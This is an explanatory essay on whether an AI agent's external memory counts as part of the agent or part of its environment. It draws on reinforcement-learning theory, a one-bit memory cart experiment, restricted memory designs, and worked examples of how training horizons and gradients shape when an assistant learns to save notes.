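# Whether external memory belongs to an AI agent or to its environment

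## The question and the terms it needs

An AI system's external memory is storage outside its trained parameters that the system can write to and later read. It can be as small as one bit in a simulation or as large as a company's notes on all its customers. With external memory, a chat assistant can carry a fact from one conversation into the next without any change to its neural network.

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a documentation page for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives the example of a user who types "Remember that customer Acme Corp prefers email follow-ups." Claude can then request a change to a text file in a directory of memory files. Software that the developer wrote carries out the request on storage the developer chose, then sends back the result. Claude can read the preference from the file in a later conversation.

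Saving that note can be described in two ways, and the file has the same contents in both. In the agent framing, the file is part of the agent, so the assistant has modified itself, and it later behaves differently because it is now a slightly different agent. In the environment framing, the file is outside the agent, so the assistant has acted on its environment, much as it would by sending an email, and it later observes the result.

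The choice matters because some claims about AI agents assume a boundary between the agent and its environment. Examples are the claims that a system optimises only for its current task and that its actions can affect only a limited part of the world. Both are harder to apply to a system that leaves notes for its own later use, and whether it counts as an exception may depend on whether the notes belong to the agent or to the environment.

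### Agents, environments and episodes

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto define the agent as the learner and decision maker and the environment as everything outside it. At each step, the agent receives a representation of its situation and selects an action, and the environment then returns a reward and a new situation. The policy is the rule that maps what the agent receives to what it does. In current systems, the policy is often a neural network, whose parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

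In the simplest problems, the agent sees the full state, which is everything about the present that affects what happens next. Usually the agent receives an observation that leaves out something relevant about the state, and the problem is then called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a POMDP by its sets of states, observations, actions and rewards, along with two probability rules, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The first rule, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability of the next state s′ and reward r after action a in state s. The second, ω(o | s), gives the probability of observation o in state s.

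A memoryless policy uses only the current input. Toro Icarte and colleagues cite a 1994 result by Singh and colleagues that, in a POMDP, the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with access to the whole history. But a memoryless policy can do much better if the current input includes the contents of a memory. The term "memoryless" therefore applies only to the policy, and the larger system may still have a memory.

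For a chat assistant, the policy is a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and produces text. The model's context window is the limited amount of text it can take in at one time. A session is one conversation or run, after which the model's context clears. When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic automatically adds an instruction telling Claude to assume that its context window could reset at any moment and that it would then lose any progress it has not recorded in its files.

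A large memory will not fit into the context window, so something has to select from it. A retrieval store is an external memory from which software fetches selected entries and places them in the model's input. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, distinguishes the whole repository, M, from the part that reaches the model at step t, m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t), where o_t is the current observation. The action then depends on the system instruction, o_t and m_t. An entry that the software never fetches has no direct effect on what the model does.

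The same survey treats the model's parameters as frozen, and *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) describes memory as working through retrieval, without updating them. Since the network doesn't change, anyone who calls a saved note self-modification must mean that the agent is something larger than the network.

An episode is the stretch of interaction over which a training procedure adds up reward, such as a single game of chess. It may be shorter or longer than a session, since a developer could add up reward over part of one conversation or over a month of conversations with one customer. A system is myopic if it optimises only for outcomes within a stated limit, such as the current episode. The limit must be specified because the same system can be short-sighted on the scale of a month but far-sighted on the scale of an hour. An agent's sphere of influence is the set of variables that its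 actions can causally affect.

In Sutton and Barto's account, every episode ends with a reset, and the next one begins independently of how the last one ended. If a developer treats each session as an episode but keeps the memory store between sessions, the episodes are no longer independent, because session 2 depends on the notes session 1 left behind. Toro Icarte and colleagues avoid this by drawing the memory's starting contents from a fixed distribution at the beginning of every episode. An assistant that did the same at the start of every session would lose its notes about customers from earlier sessions.

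### Whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily

Sutton and Barto's general rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to its environment. A robot's motors, linkages and sensors therefore usually count as environment, because the agent can send a voltage to a motor but cannot directly set the arm's position. The same goes for a person's muscles and skeleton. The computation of reward is always part of the environment, even when it happens inside the same machine as the agent, because it defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward at will would have no task.

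The boundary therefore need not be the physical one, and Sutton and Barto remark that it usually lies inside the surface of the body. They call it "the limit of the agent's absolute control, not of its knowledge". A person may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works, for example, and still face the problem of solving it. They also let the boundary depend on the purpose of the analysis. In a complicated robot, a high-level agent's choices can be part of the state that a lower-level agent faces. In one exercise they ask where to draw the line for a driver (at the brain, the steering wheel, the tyres or the choice of destination) and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one place over another.

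A store that an assistant can write to is a hard case for this rule. Claude can ask to write any text to a memory file, or to rename or delete the file, but Anthropic makes the developer's application responsible for running every operation. Anthropic also advises developers to reject paths outside the memory directory, strip out sensitive data before a write if they need stronger guarantees, cap file sizes, and delete files that have gone unread for a long time. A write that Claude requests can therefore fail, and a file it has written can later be deleted.

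People and other agents can also change what is in an agent's external memory. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can correct or delete what the assistant has remembered, and that parents and workspace administrators have some control over the memory settings. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents share. Some stores are read-only, and a developer can restore an earlier version from a store's history. An agent that reads from such a store may be reading text that another agent wrote and a human then edited.

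The assistant's own maker is the most awkward of these other writers. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's original saved memories, launched in April 2024, changed only during a conversation. In April 2025 the company added a background process that writes memories from past chats, and in 2026 it launched a new memory system built on that process. This is unremarkable under the environment framing, since many processes change an environment while an agent is away. The agent framing is harder to apply because it requires deciding whether the background process is also part of the agent and, if so, whether the assistant modified itself while it was not in any conversation.

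Even a note that survives all of this may not be retrieved. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not retain every detail and does not search a user's history for every response. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the company's own score for factual recall as 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% in 2025. OpenAI grades whether the final response uses the fact correctly, so these scores are not retrieval rates, and a failure could come from saving, retrieving or using the note.

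Taken strictly, then, the rule puts the store outside the agent, along with much that nobody wants to exclude. A deployed language model ordinarily cannot change its own parameters, so the rule would assign them to the environment too, leaving the agent nothing to decide with. The rule seems to work only after somebody has specified what makes the decisions. We can then use it to sort the remaining parts by whether the decision maker fully controls them. Sutton and Barto come close to saying this when they write that, in practice, selecting the states, actions and rewards settles the boundary.

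If control is the criterion, the answer can also change over time. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, Gupta suggests that the line between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control over its environment and understanding of it. On that view, a private file with perfectly reliable reads and writes would count as part of the agent more readily than a shared database with an administrator, even if both held the same text.

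Surveys of language-model agents disagree about where memory belongs. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) lists modifying a shared memory buffer among actions on the external environment, along with moving through a room and editing a software repository. This classification may depend on the buffer being shared. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) puts reading and writing inside the agent's own loop. The agent reads from memory after receiving an input and before acting, then writes after acting and includes the environment's response in what it writes. The survey stresses that the agent's decisions determine what it writes and that what it has written shapes later decisions, so one bad write can cause trouble for many steps. *From Storage to Experience* describes the store as a bridge between the model's frozen knowledge and the changing environment, which more or less leaves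 the question open.

### What the choice can change

The question may be only about how we use words, and the mathematics gives this suspicion some support. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function from histories to actions and an environment as a function from histories to observations. It notes that swapping the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. These definitions alone don't specify which side has goals.

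Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, works out more exactly what depends on the boundary. He starts with a program that learns to play video games from the screen. Engineers commonly shrink the image before passing it to the network, and this step can be counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. For a fixed set of functions that the learner can choose among, many algorithms behave identically under both descriptions. But the optimal value function, which gives the best total reward obtainable after each action in each state, generally differs between the two, as do the guarantees that theorists prove with it.

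His smallest example has only one available action, which earns 1 in situation A and 0 in situation B. The situations are equally likely, and the learner cannot tell them apart, so it predicts 0.5 for both. If the distinction between A and B is lost outside the agent, the environment has a single state with a random reward that averages 0.5. The prediction is then exactly right, and a standard theorem gives a lower bound of 0.5 on the average reward. If the distinction is lost inside the agent, the environment has two states and the prediction is wrong in each. The theorem then subtracts a penalty for the prediction error, which lowers the bound to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. The learner earns 0.5 on average in both cases because it has no other action to take.

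Memory should follow this pattern up to a point. Redescribing a finished system will not change what it writes, but it may change which general statements about the system are true. The comparison is limited because Jiang holds the learner fixed. Engineers who think of a memory as part of the agent may build and train a different system from engineers who think of it as part of the world, and the two systems can then behave differently.

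### Two sessions and one note

A small numerical example makes the framings easier to compare. An assistant serves the same customer in two sessions. The customer has a fixed preference X, equally likely to be email or telephone. In session 1 the assistant learns X and makes decision D1, whether to save a note M that records X. Saving the note lowers U1, the reward for session 1, by 0.1 because the write takes time. Then the context clears. In session 2 the assistant, with its parameters unchanged, makes decision D2, a guess at X. The reward U2 is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

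The store returns a saved note 80% of the time, a figure made up for this example. The assistant always guesses correctly when it gets the note and is right half the time otherwise. Saving a note therefore raises its chance of guessing correctly from 0.5 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

| Decision D1 | U1 | Expected U2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the note | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Do not save it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
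| Difference | −0.1 | +0.4 | +0.3 |

Saving the note is worth +0.3 over both sessions but −0.1 over the first alone. An assistant that optimises for the sum will save it, and one that is myopic with respect to session 1 will not. Training rewards saving if each episode spans both sessions, but penalises it in session 1 if each session is its own episode.

Unreliable retrieval makes the note less valuable but doesn't settle where it belongs. If the store returned the note with probability r, the gain in session 2 would be 0.5r, so saving would still be worthwhile over both sessions for any r above 0.2. Interference by others has a similar effect. If someone's edit reverses a saved note with probability q and the assistant still trusts what it reads, success in session 2 falls to 0.9 − 0.8q, and saving is no longer worthwhile once q passes 0.375.

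Under both framings, D1 affects M, M affects what the assistant receives in session 2, and that affects D2 and U2. The framings differ on whether D1 changes anything outside the agent before session 2 begins. In the environment framing it does, because the change to M is already a change in the world. In the agent framing, M is part of the agent that will make D2, so nothing outside the agent changes before session 2 apart from the resources the write uses.

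Arguments over which framing is right use several tests of whether a store belongs to the agent. Under Sutton and Barto's control test, it does if the agent can change it arbitrarily. Under the training-signal test, it does if the process that adjusts the policy also passes through the memory's reads and writes. The functional-role test is whether the store does the work of internal memory, regardless of its location. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) applies this test by measuring how much internal capacity a learner can save by leaving traces in its surroundings. The statistical-separation test involves finding a set of variables whose values, once known, make the inside of a system independent of the outside, then checking which side the store is on. Under the causal-adaptation test, something is an agent if it would change its behaviour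 in response to a change in the consequences of an action.

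## A cart with one bit of external memory

*Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) describes a simulated cart with the smallest possible external memory, one bit. The cart fetches loads along a straight track. It starts at the Unload end, drives to the Load end, and earns a reward when it gets back to Unload with a load. At each step it can move left or right. It can tell when it is at either end, but the locations in between all look the same, and it cannot tell whether it is carrying anything.

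With five locations, the round trip takes eight moves. No memoryless policy can drive it, because the three middle locations look the same on the way out as on the way back. If the policy always goes right there, the cart reaches Load and then moves back and forth between Load and the location to its left forever. The cart never gets past the first middle location if the policy always goes left. Tossing a coin at each middle location eventually works. A fair coin takes an average of 16 moves to cross the track, or 32 for the round trip. A biased coin is slower overall because it loses more time in one direction than it saves in the other.

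One bit solves the problem. The policy sets the bit at Unload, clears it at Load, and uses it in between to decide which way to go.

| Observation | Bit | Move | Bit afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unload | 0 or 1 | right | 1 |
| In between | 1 | right | 1 |
| In between | 0 | left | 0 |
| Load | 0 or 1 | left | 0 |

This policy is still memoryless, because the bit is part of its input.

Peshkin and colleagues call their approach stigmergy, a term from the study of insects for when the results of an insect's activity stimulate further activity. Roboticists use it when an agent's changes to the world affect its own later behaviour. The paper's everyday examples are a grocery list, a string tied round a finger, and a book left by the door as a reminder to take it to work. All of these fit the environment framing. But the researchers' description of their architecture divides the agent into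 two components, a set of memory bits and a reinforcement-learning agent that reads and changes them. So "agent" sometimes means the learner alone and sometimes the learner together with its bits. This ambiguity doesn't affect the learning algorithm, which deals only with the learner's inputs and outputs.

### Two ways to add a write

A policy can be given the ability to write to L bits in two ways. The first adds separate write actions, one for each bit. The second attaches a write to every ordinary action, which multiplies the number of actions by 2^L. With the cart's two moves and ten bits of memory, the first gives 12 actions and the second 2,048. Peshkin and colleagues usually prefer separate actions for this reason. In their experiments, they used two write actions for the single bit, one to set it and one to clear it.

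A separate write takes a time step in which the cart does not move. Because later rewards are discounted, this delay makes remembering look slightly worse than it should, although most algorithms can correct for it by not discounting write steps. The policy in the table above needs only eight steps because it combines each write with a move. The optimal trial length in the experiments was nine steps, as expected if the bit starts at the value for driving right and the cart stops once, at Load, to change it.

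Whether a write takes a turn affects which framing feels more natural. If it does, the write looks like any other action on the world and carries a penalty, like the customer note that lowered the first session's reward by 0.1. If the cart can write while it moves, without a penalty, the write looks more like an update to an internal state. But the bit's contents guide the cart in the same way in both designs.

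### Learning to use the bit

The researchers compared two learning algorithms. SARSA estimates Q(x, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a on input x. Its simplest version updates the estimate after every step:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α[r + γQ(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, x′ and a′ are the next input and action, α is the learning rate and γ is the discount factor. Each estimate therefore relies on the next one, and a parameter λ controls how heavily. At λ = 1, the algorithm is a Monte Carlo method, which waits until the end of the trial and then moves each estimate towards the reward that actually followed.

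VAPS, an algorithm by Baird and Moore, can adjust the policy's action probabilities directly. The version Peshkin and colleagues used compares how often the policy took each action on a given input with how often it would be expected to, given its probabilities. A surprising result therefore changes the probabilities of unlikely actions most.

Each algorithm had 50 runs of 1,000 trials on the five-location track. A trial that lasted four times the optimal length ended with a reward of −1. The two algorithms performed about equally well. Most runs settled at nine steps, though some reached nine and then diverged.

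The researchers then added a second loading location and punished the cart if it loaded at the wrong one. VAPS consistently came close to the optimal policy, but SARSA did not. Even under a good policy, the cart sometimes explores and picks up the wrong load. SARSA then lowers its estimates for all the choices in the trial equally, including the good ones, whereas VAPS attributes more of the failure to the wrong turn.

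Both algorithms worked best on these tracks when they made little or no use of the link between successive estimates. SARSA did best with λ = 1, and VAPS did best when it relied almost entirely on total reward. This is because the cart's input is not a full state even with the bit, since it indicates which way to drive but not which of the middle locations the cart is in.

### A general recipe for external memory

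Toro Icarte and colleagues generalise the cart's bit by defining an external memory as a tuple ⟨M, W, Γ, η⟩. M is the set of possible memory contents, W is the set of write actions, Γ gives the probabilities of the new contents after each step, and η is the distribution of the starting contents. For the cart, M and W are both {0, 1}, and Γ sets the bit to whatever the policy wrote.

At each step the policy receives a pair ⟨o, m⟩, the observation and the memory contents, and produces a pair ⟨a, w⟩, an ordinary action and a write. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the original problem together with the memory a memory-augmented environment, so their terminology adopts the environment framing. They show that it is itself a POMDP, with states ⟨s, m, o⟩ and the following probabilities for each step:

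p′(⟨s′, m′, o′⟩, r | ⟨s, m, o⟩, ⟨a, w⟩) = p(s′, r | s, a) × ω(o′ | s′) × Γ(m′ | m, w, o, a, r, o′)

The first two factors are the original problem's rules for states, rewards and observations. The write w appears only in the third factor, so it can affect the rest of the world only through what the policy does after reading the memory.

The best memoryless policy in the enlarged problem is at least as good as the best one in the original, because a policy can ignore the memory. It matches the best policy with access to the whole history if the memory can distinguish any two histories that imply different probabilities for the hidden state. For a binary memory, Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that ⌈log₂|O|⌉ + ⌈log₂|A|⌉ + ⌈log₂u⌉ bits are enough. |O| and |A| are the numbers of observations and actions, and u is the largest number of different beliefs about the state that can accompany a single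 observation. On the five-location track, u is 6 because the cart may be in any of three middle locations, loaded or empty. The formula gives 2 + 1 + 3 = 6 bits, but one is enough because the policy needs only the cart's direction, not its exact position.

### The same bit inside the agent

The bit can just as well go inside the agent. A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed set of internal nodes. Each node specifies an action, or probabilities for several actions, and each new observation determines which node comes next. The cart needs two nodes, one for driving right and one for driving left, and the track needs no added memory. The controller switches to the left-driving node when it observes Load, switches to the right-driving node when it observes Unload, and stays at its current node after any other observation.

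*Learning Finite-State Controllers for Partially Observable Environments* (Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues 2013, originally 1999) points out that finite-state controllers are another way to model the external-memory policies of the cart experiments. To convert a memoryless policy with L bits into a controller, we make one node for each combination of observation and memory contents, 2^L|O| in all. In node (o, m), the controller takes the action that the policy would take on that input. If the policy would write m′ and the next observation is o′, the controller moves to node (o′, m′). With one bit and three observations, the cart gets 2 × 3 = 6 nodes. Three of them drive right and set the bit, and the other three drive left and clear it, so the six reduce to two.

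The conversion also works in reverse if we store the controller's last node in the external memory. On each new observation, a memoryless policy reads the stored node, computes the next one, takes the corresponding action and writes the new node back. If a policy's writes and moves are random but correlated, the controller's next node must be allowed to depend on the last action too. The memory may also need a blank starting value. With these provisions, every sequence of observations and actions has the same probability in both versions.

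The equivalence extends to learning. Meuleau and colleagues adapted VAPS to train controllers, so that it adjusts the probabilities of moving between nodes as well as the probabilities of actions. If the bit is in the environment, the chance of changing it is an action probability. If it is in the agent, the same chance is a transition probability. The algorithm updates both in the same way, so the researchers conclude that it is the same algorithm under either interpretation. Two engineers who disagreed about where the bit belonged could therefore use it to train identical carts. (Methods that pass gradients through the memory are another matter.)

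The researchers also tried controllers on a harder task, in which a cart must balance a pole without observing its own speed or the pole's. Memoryless policies failed. Controllers with more nodes did better, up to ten, the most the researchers tried, but training stopped at 500,000 trials, too early to tell how good the controllers would eventually become.

Putting the memory inside the agent doesn't make it easier to find a good way of using it. A companion paper, *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies* (Meuleau, Kim and colleagues, 2013), combines a controller and its environment into one process whose state consists of a controller node and an environment state. The decision maker sees the node but not the environment state, so this process is also a POMDP. Finding the best deterministic controller of a given size is then the same task as finding the best deterministic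 memoryless policy in the combined process. That task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

The two framings differ on the cart's sphere of influence, which always includes the cart's position and load but includes the bit only if the bit is part of the environment. The conclusions about myopia are the same under both framings. Changing the bit brings no immediate reward and leads to reward only when the cart gets home, so a cart that optimises only for the next step has no reason to change it, while one that optimises for the whole episode does. A write can't affect later episodes in this construction, because the memory is reset at the start of each one.

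### Writing down something that has not happened

Learning is hard when the policy can write a memory bit at will. Toro Icarte and colleagues demonstrate this in the gravity domain, a small grid world where an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a cookie. A force pulls the agent down, so when it tries to move up, it moves down 90% of the time. Pressing a button turns the force off, but the agent cannot observe whether the force is on. The best plan is to press the button, use one bit to record that the force is off, and then go to the cookie.

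They tried two standard algorithms with this bit, and neither learned to solve the problem consistently. The first was Q-learning, a one-step method like the simplest SARSA, except that it updates its estimates using the best next action rather than the one actually taken. The second was an actor-critic method, which learns a policy and value estimates together, in this case looking five steps ahead.

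The policy can write "force off" without pressing the button. Once the learner has a high value estimate for that input, writing the bit early appears to take it from a poor situation to a good one, but the force is still on, and the agent heads for the cookie against it. The agent has given itself a false belief if the bit is part of the agent, or tampered with a gauge it relies on if the bit is part of the environment. Both descriptions are apt, and the learning problem is the same.

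To address this, Toro Icarte and colleagues restrict what the policy can write. Their O memory has a fixed number of slots, and at each step the policy decides only whether to save the current observation. A new entry replaces the oldest. The policy can still save the wrong observations, but not ones that never occurred. An OA memory works the same way but also stores the accompanying action. In both, the choice of whether to save only doubles the number of actions, however many slots there are.

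Under Sutton and Barto's control test, the freely writable bit most clearly belongs to the agent, because the policy can set it to either value at any time. The policy only partly controls an O memory, because it chooses when to save but the environment determines what there is to save. Oddly, the test therefore places the O memory closer to the environment, even though it is easier to learn with.

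However, restricting the contents doesn't make the enlarged problem fully observable. In the recall task, every observation is identical and the episode ends after three actions. The reward is 1 if the agent takes actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order, and 0 otherwise. An OA memory with one slot is enough for a perfect policy. When the slot is empty, the agent takes action 1 and saves it. When the slot contains action 1, the agent takes action 2 and saves it. When it contains action 2, the agent takes action 3.

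Now suppose the agent takes action 2 first and saves it. The slot contains action 2, as it would after a correct start, but the agent can no longer get the reward. The same input can therefore lead to different outcomes depending on what the agent did earlier. This means the enlarged problem is not Markov, because the current input doesn't contain everything relevant to what happens next.

Q-learning fails to keep the perfect policy because it overvalues starting with action 2. Under that policy, taking action 3 when the slot contains action 2 is worth 1. Q-learning looks one step ahead, so it values starting with action 2 at γ × 1, or 0.95 at the experiments' discount factor. It values the correct start at γ², or about 0.90, because the reward is two steps away. It therefore switches to the wrong start, earns nothing, corrects itself and later switches again. Toro Icarte and colleagues call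 such transitions non-Markovian shortcuts. In this task, a two-bit binary memory has more of them than the one-slot OA memory, and q-learning was less stable with the binary memory.

Looking further ahead helps because the estimate then depends more on rewards the agent actually received. In the gravity domain, an actor-critic method that looked 20 steps ahead did far better than the five-step version. A larger memory also helped because fewer histories then look alike.

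### How well the restricted memories work

Toro Icarte and colleagues then tested these memories on larger problems using PPO, a widely used algorithm for training policies. They compared the memories with binary memories and with an LSTM, a neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. Each result is an average of 30 runs.

Two of the problems involve rooms joined by a hallway, where the agent passes through long stretches of identical observations and must remember what it saw earlier. PPO solved both with six-slot O and OA memories, but with an LSTM it did no better than acting at random. In two grid worlds designed to test memory, agents with the three-slot versions learned good policies on every run, while about half of the LSTM runs ended with poor ones. Results were more mixed in two Atari games. The O memory beat the LSTM in Seaquest and roughly matched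 a buffer that always keeps the last three observations in Pong. The OA memory did badly in both games with PPO, but well in Pong with a different algorithm.

Training with an O memory was between 1.06 and 9.85 times as fast as with an LSTM on ordinary processors. Binary memories trained about as quickly, so speed doesn't explain why they did worse. In one hallway problem, PPO ran 10.13 times as fast with six bits as with an LSTM. The comparison with LSTMs is less controlled. In the hallway problems, for example, the LSTM version looked 128 steps ahead and the others 2,048. The researchers chose the LSTM's settings because these worked slightly better than the others they tried, but a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

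Even a large enough memory doesn't guarantee that a learner will find the best way to use it. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove this with a two-step task that has four actions, numbered 0 to 3. The best sequence is 0 then 2, which earns 1. If the second action is random, though, starting with 0 earns −0.75 on average, because one of the possible second actions loses 5. Starting with 1 earns about 0.19. An idealised learner with perfect value estimates begins with random choices and improves in small steps. It drifts towards starting with 1 and ends up earning 0.75. This happens with a binary memory of any size. With a one-slot OA memory, the learner found the optimal policy in their experiment, apparently because the saved action shows which action it started with. In a variant of the recall task, however, the same learner got stuck with one slot, though not with more.

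### What changes when the boundary moves

Jiang lists which quantities depend on where we draw the boundary. The average total reward of a fixed policy, measured from the problem's usual starting conditions, doesn't depend on it, because we can estimate that average by running the policy many times without choosing a boundary. The cart that follows the table gets home in eight moves whether we count its bit as part of the agent or part of the environment.

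The value of a situation does depend on the boundary, as in Jiang's example of situations A and B. If the bit is in the environment, "in between, with the bit at 0" is part of the environment's state. If the bit is in the agent, the environment's state consists only of the cart's location and load. The boundary also changes the Bellman equation, which requires the value of each situation to equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. The Bellman error measures how far an estimate departs from this equation. Jiang argues that, because the error depends on the boundary, nobody can determine it for a single estimate from ordinary experience, even with unlimited data. This fits the results above. One-step methods, which struggled, treat the pair of observation and memory as if it obeyed a Bellman equation, which in general it doesn't. Monte Carlo methods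 don't need that assumption because they use the total reward that actually followed.

The optimal policy and its reward can change too. At the extreme, Jiang counts all the random numbers that a simulator will use as part of the environment's initial state. Everything afterwards is then deterministic, and the optimal policy is that of an agent that knows every chance event in advance. In the gravity domain, such an agent would know which attempts to move up would succeed, and it might sometimes do better to skip the button.

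Some planning algorithms repeatedly return to an earlier state to try different actions. The boundary between agent and environment also affects what state they return to. Jiang contrasts copying a simulator's entire memory with replaying the same observations and actions from the start of the episode. Resetting the cart's environment restores the bit only if the bit is part of that environment. Otherwise, the cart may resume its outward trip with the bit left over from its return trip, and drive the wrong way.

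The boundary also matters for imitation learning. Jiang constructs a problem where the expert sees a variable that is hidden from the learner. Seeing it guarantees the expert the final reward, so the expert's earlier choices make no difference. The learner does need to make good choices earlier, and the expert's demonstrations can be useless for learning them. The cart would have a similar problem. An expert with a sensor for the load would drive the eight moves perfectly and have no reason to use the bit. In the middle locations it would go right three times and left three times, and a learner without the sensor couldn't tell the two cases apart. If the learner copied those frequencies, it would go left or right with equal probability, and its round trip would take 32 moves on average.

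## Networks trained through their memory, and networks that are not

The algorithm that trained the cart worked the same way whether its bit counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. Most neural networks learn by a method that can treat the two cases differently. It works backwards through the operations that produced an output to compute a gradient, the direction of parameter change that improves performance fastest. If those operations include reading and writing a memory, the gradient can pass through the memory.

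This suggests a strict version of the training-signal test, in which a memory belongs to the agent if training gradients pass through it and to the environment otherwise. Engineers could apply the test by reading the training code, without first settling what an agent is. The test also has some intuitive appeal, because a gradient that passes through a memory trains the network to write to it and read from it together.

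### Recurrent policies

A recurrent policy carries a hidden state h, a list of numbers, from one step to the next. Given the observation o_t and the hidden state h_t, φ(o_t, h_t) gives the action and ψ(o_t, h_t) gives the next hidden state. Few people would call h external memory, since it exists only within the network's computation.

Backpropagation through time trains both functions. The software records a stretch of experience, treats the steps as layers of one deep network, and works backwards from each error. To find how the hidden state at one step affected a much later error, it multiplies together the effect of each hidden state on the next. If every factor is 0.9, the product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, so the early step gets almost no training. If every factor is 1.1, the product is almost 14,000 and training becomes unstable. The LSTM's design reduces this problem, but *Transformer-XL*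 (2019), a paper on giving language models longer memories, cites a finding that LSTM language models use only about 200 words of context on average.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, tried a recurrent policy on Atari games. They started from a neural-network version of Q-learning that took the last four screens as input, because a single screen doesn't show which way a ball is moving. They replaced one of its layers with an LSTM and gave it one screen at a time. In a version of Pong that blanked out each screen with probability 0.5, the recurrent network still played well. On nine ordinary games it did about as well on average as the four-screen network, though it scored far higher in Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and far lower in Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923).

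In training, each update started at a random point in a game with the hidden state set to zero, and gradients passed back through at most ten steps. Hausknecht and Stone note that zeroing the state makes it harder for the network to learn to remember anything for more than ten steps. Truncated backpropagation through time, an older method, also cuts experience into segments, but it starts each segment with the final hidden state of the previous one, so information carries over between segments even though gradients do not.

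The ten-step limit applies to the memory more than to the actions. Because each Q-learning estimate builds on the next one, a reward 1,000 steps away can gradually raise the estimates for the actions that lead to it. The gradient that shapes the hidden state comes only from errors in the next ten steps, so it trains the network to store a fact only if that fact improves estimates within those steps. A memory outside the gradient's path, which the policy changes through actions, can therefore have a longer training horizon, but learning what to write to it would involve the same trouble that one-step methods had in the recall task.

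### A write that training cannot differentiate

Backpropagation calculates how a small change in what the network writes would change what it later reads. A text file may not allow such a small change, because the assistant either saves the note or doesn't.

The score-function estimator gets round this. Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, give a full derivation of it under its usual name, Reinforce. Suppose a network with parameters θ takes action a with probability p_θ(a) and then receives total reward R(a). Its expected reward is J(θ) = Σ p_θ(a)R(a), summed over the possible actions. Since ∇p = p∇log p, the gradient is

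∇J(θ) = Σ p_θ(a) ∇log p_θ(a) R(a) = E[R(a) ∇log p_θ(a)]

The last expression is an average, so training can estimate it by letting the network act and recording what happens. Only the probability of the action has to be differentiated, and the network computes that probability. The reward is treated as a plain number, so it doesn't matter whether it depended on a text file, a database or a customer's mood.

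To apply the estimator to the two-session example, suppose the assistant saves its note with probability p, given by the logistic function p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) of a single parameter θ. At θ = 0, p is 0.5, and the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.25. The expected reward over both sessions is 0.8 with the note and 0.5 without it.

Suppose first that the write is differentiable. The store can then hold a note at partial strength p, and expected reward rises linearly with p, as 0.8p + 0.5(1 − p). Backpropagation through the store gives a gradient of 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.075.

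Now suppose the assistant saves either the whole note or nothing. The estimator multiplies the total reward by 1 − p = 0.5 if it saved the note and by −p = −0.5 if it didn't. There are four possible outcomes.

| Decision D1 | Guess in session 2 | Probability | Total reward | Gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the note | Right | 0.45 | 0.9 | +0.45 |
| Save the note | Wrong | 0.05 | −0.1 | −0.05 |
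| Do not save it | Right | 0.25 | 1 | −0.50 |
| Do not save it | Wrong | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Weighted by their probabilities, the estimates average 0.075, the same as with the differentiable write. But they are much noisier, because a lucky guess without the note gives a large estimate against saving. Their standard deviation is about 0.38, five times the gradient, so training would need to average over about 105 customers to reduce the standard error to half the gradient. Subtracting a baseline from the reward reduces the noise without changing the average. With a baseline of 0.65, the expected reward at p = 0.5, about 30 customers are enough.

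If training counts only the reward from session 1, saving the note just lowers that reward by 0.1, and both methods give a gradient of 0.25 × (−0.1) = −0.025. The assistant gradually stops saving notes, even if the store is perfectly differentiable. It learns to save them when training counts both sessions, even if the store is a text file. Training can therefore fully optimise a non-differentiable store, at least in the sense that it follows the same gradient on average.

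Stopping the gradient at the store shortens the horizon only if nothing else carries the later reward back to the write. If backpropagation is the only source of learning and engineers cut it between the sessions, the learning signal for the write is −0.025. The assistant can still learn from session 2 how to use notes, but not to write them. If engineers keep the cut but multiply the log-probability of the write by the total reward, the signal returns to 0.075. They could also end training at session 1 and add an estimate of the later reward. If the estimate is accurate and takes the note into account, it adds 0.9 with the note and 0.5 without it, which also restores the signal to 0.075.

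### Continuous memory written by actions

*Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) gives simulated robots the same kind of memory as the cart's bit, but made of continuous numbers. The policy produces motor commands and a writing action a, which changes the memory from h to h + a, plus a tiny amount of noise.

If the policy chooses a = ψ(o, h) − h, the new memory is ψ(o, h), as in a recurrent network. Any recurrent network can therefore be rewritten as a non-recurrent policy with an external memory. Zhang and colleagues say that the two versions have identical computational units and differ only in whether h counts as part of the policy or part of the state.

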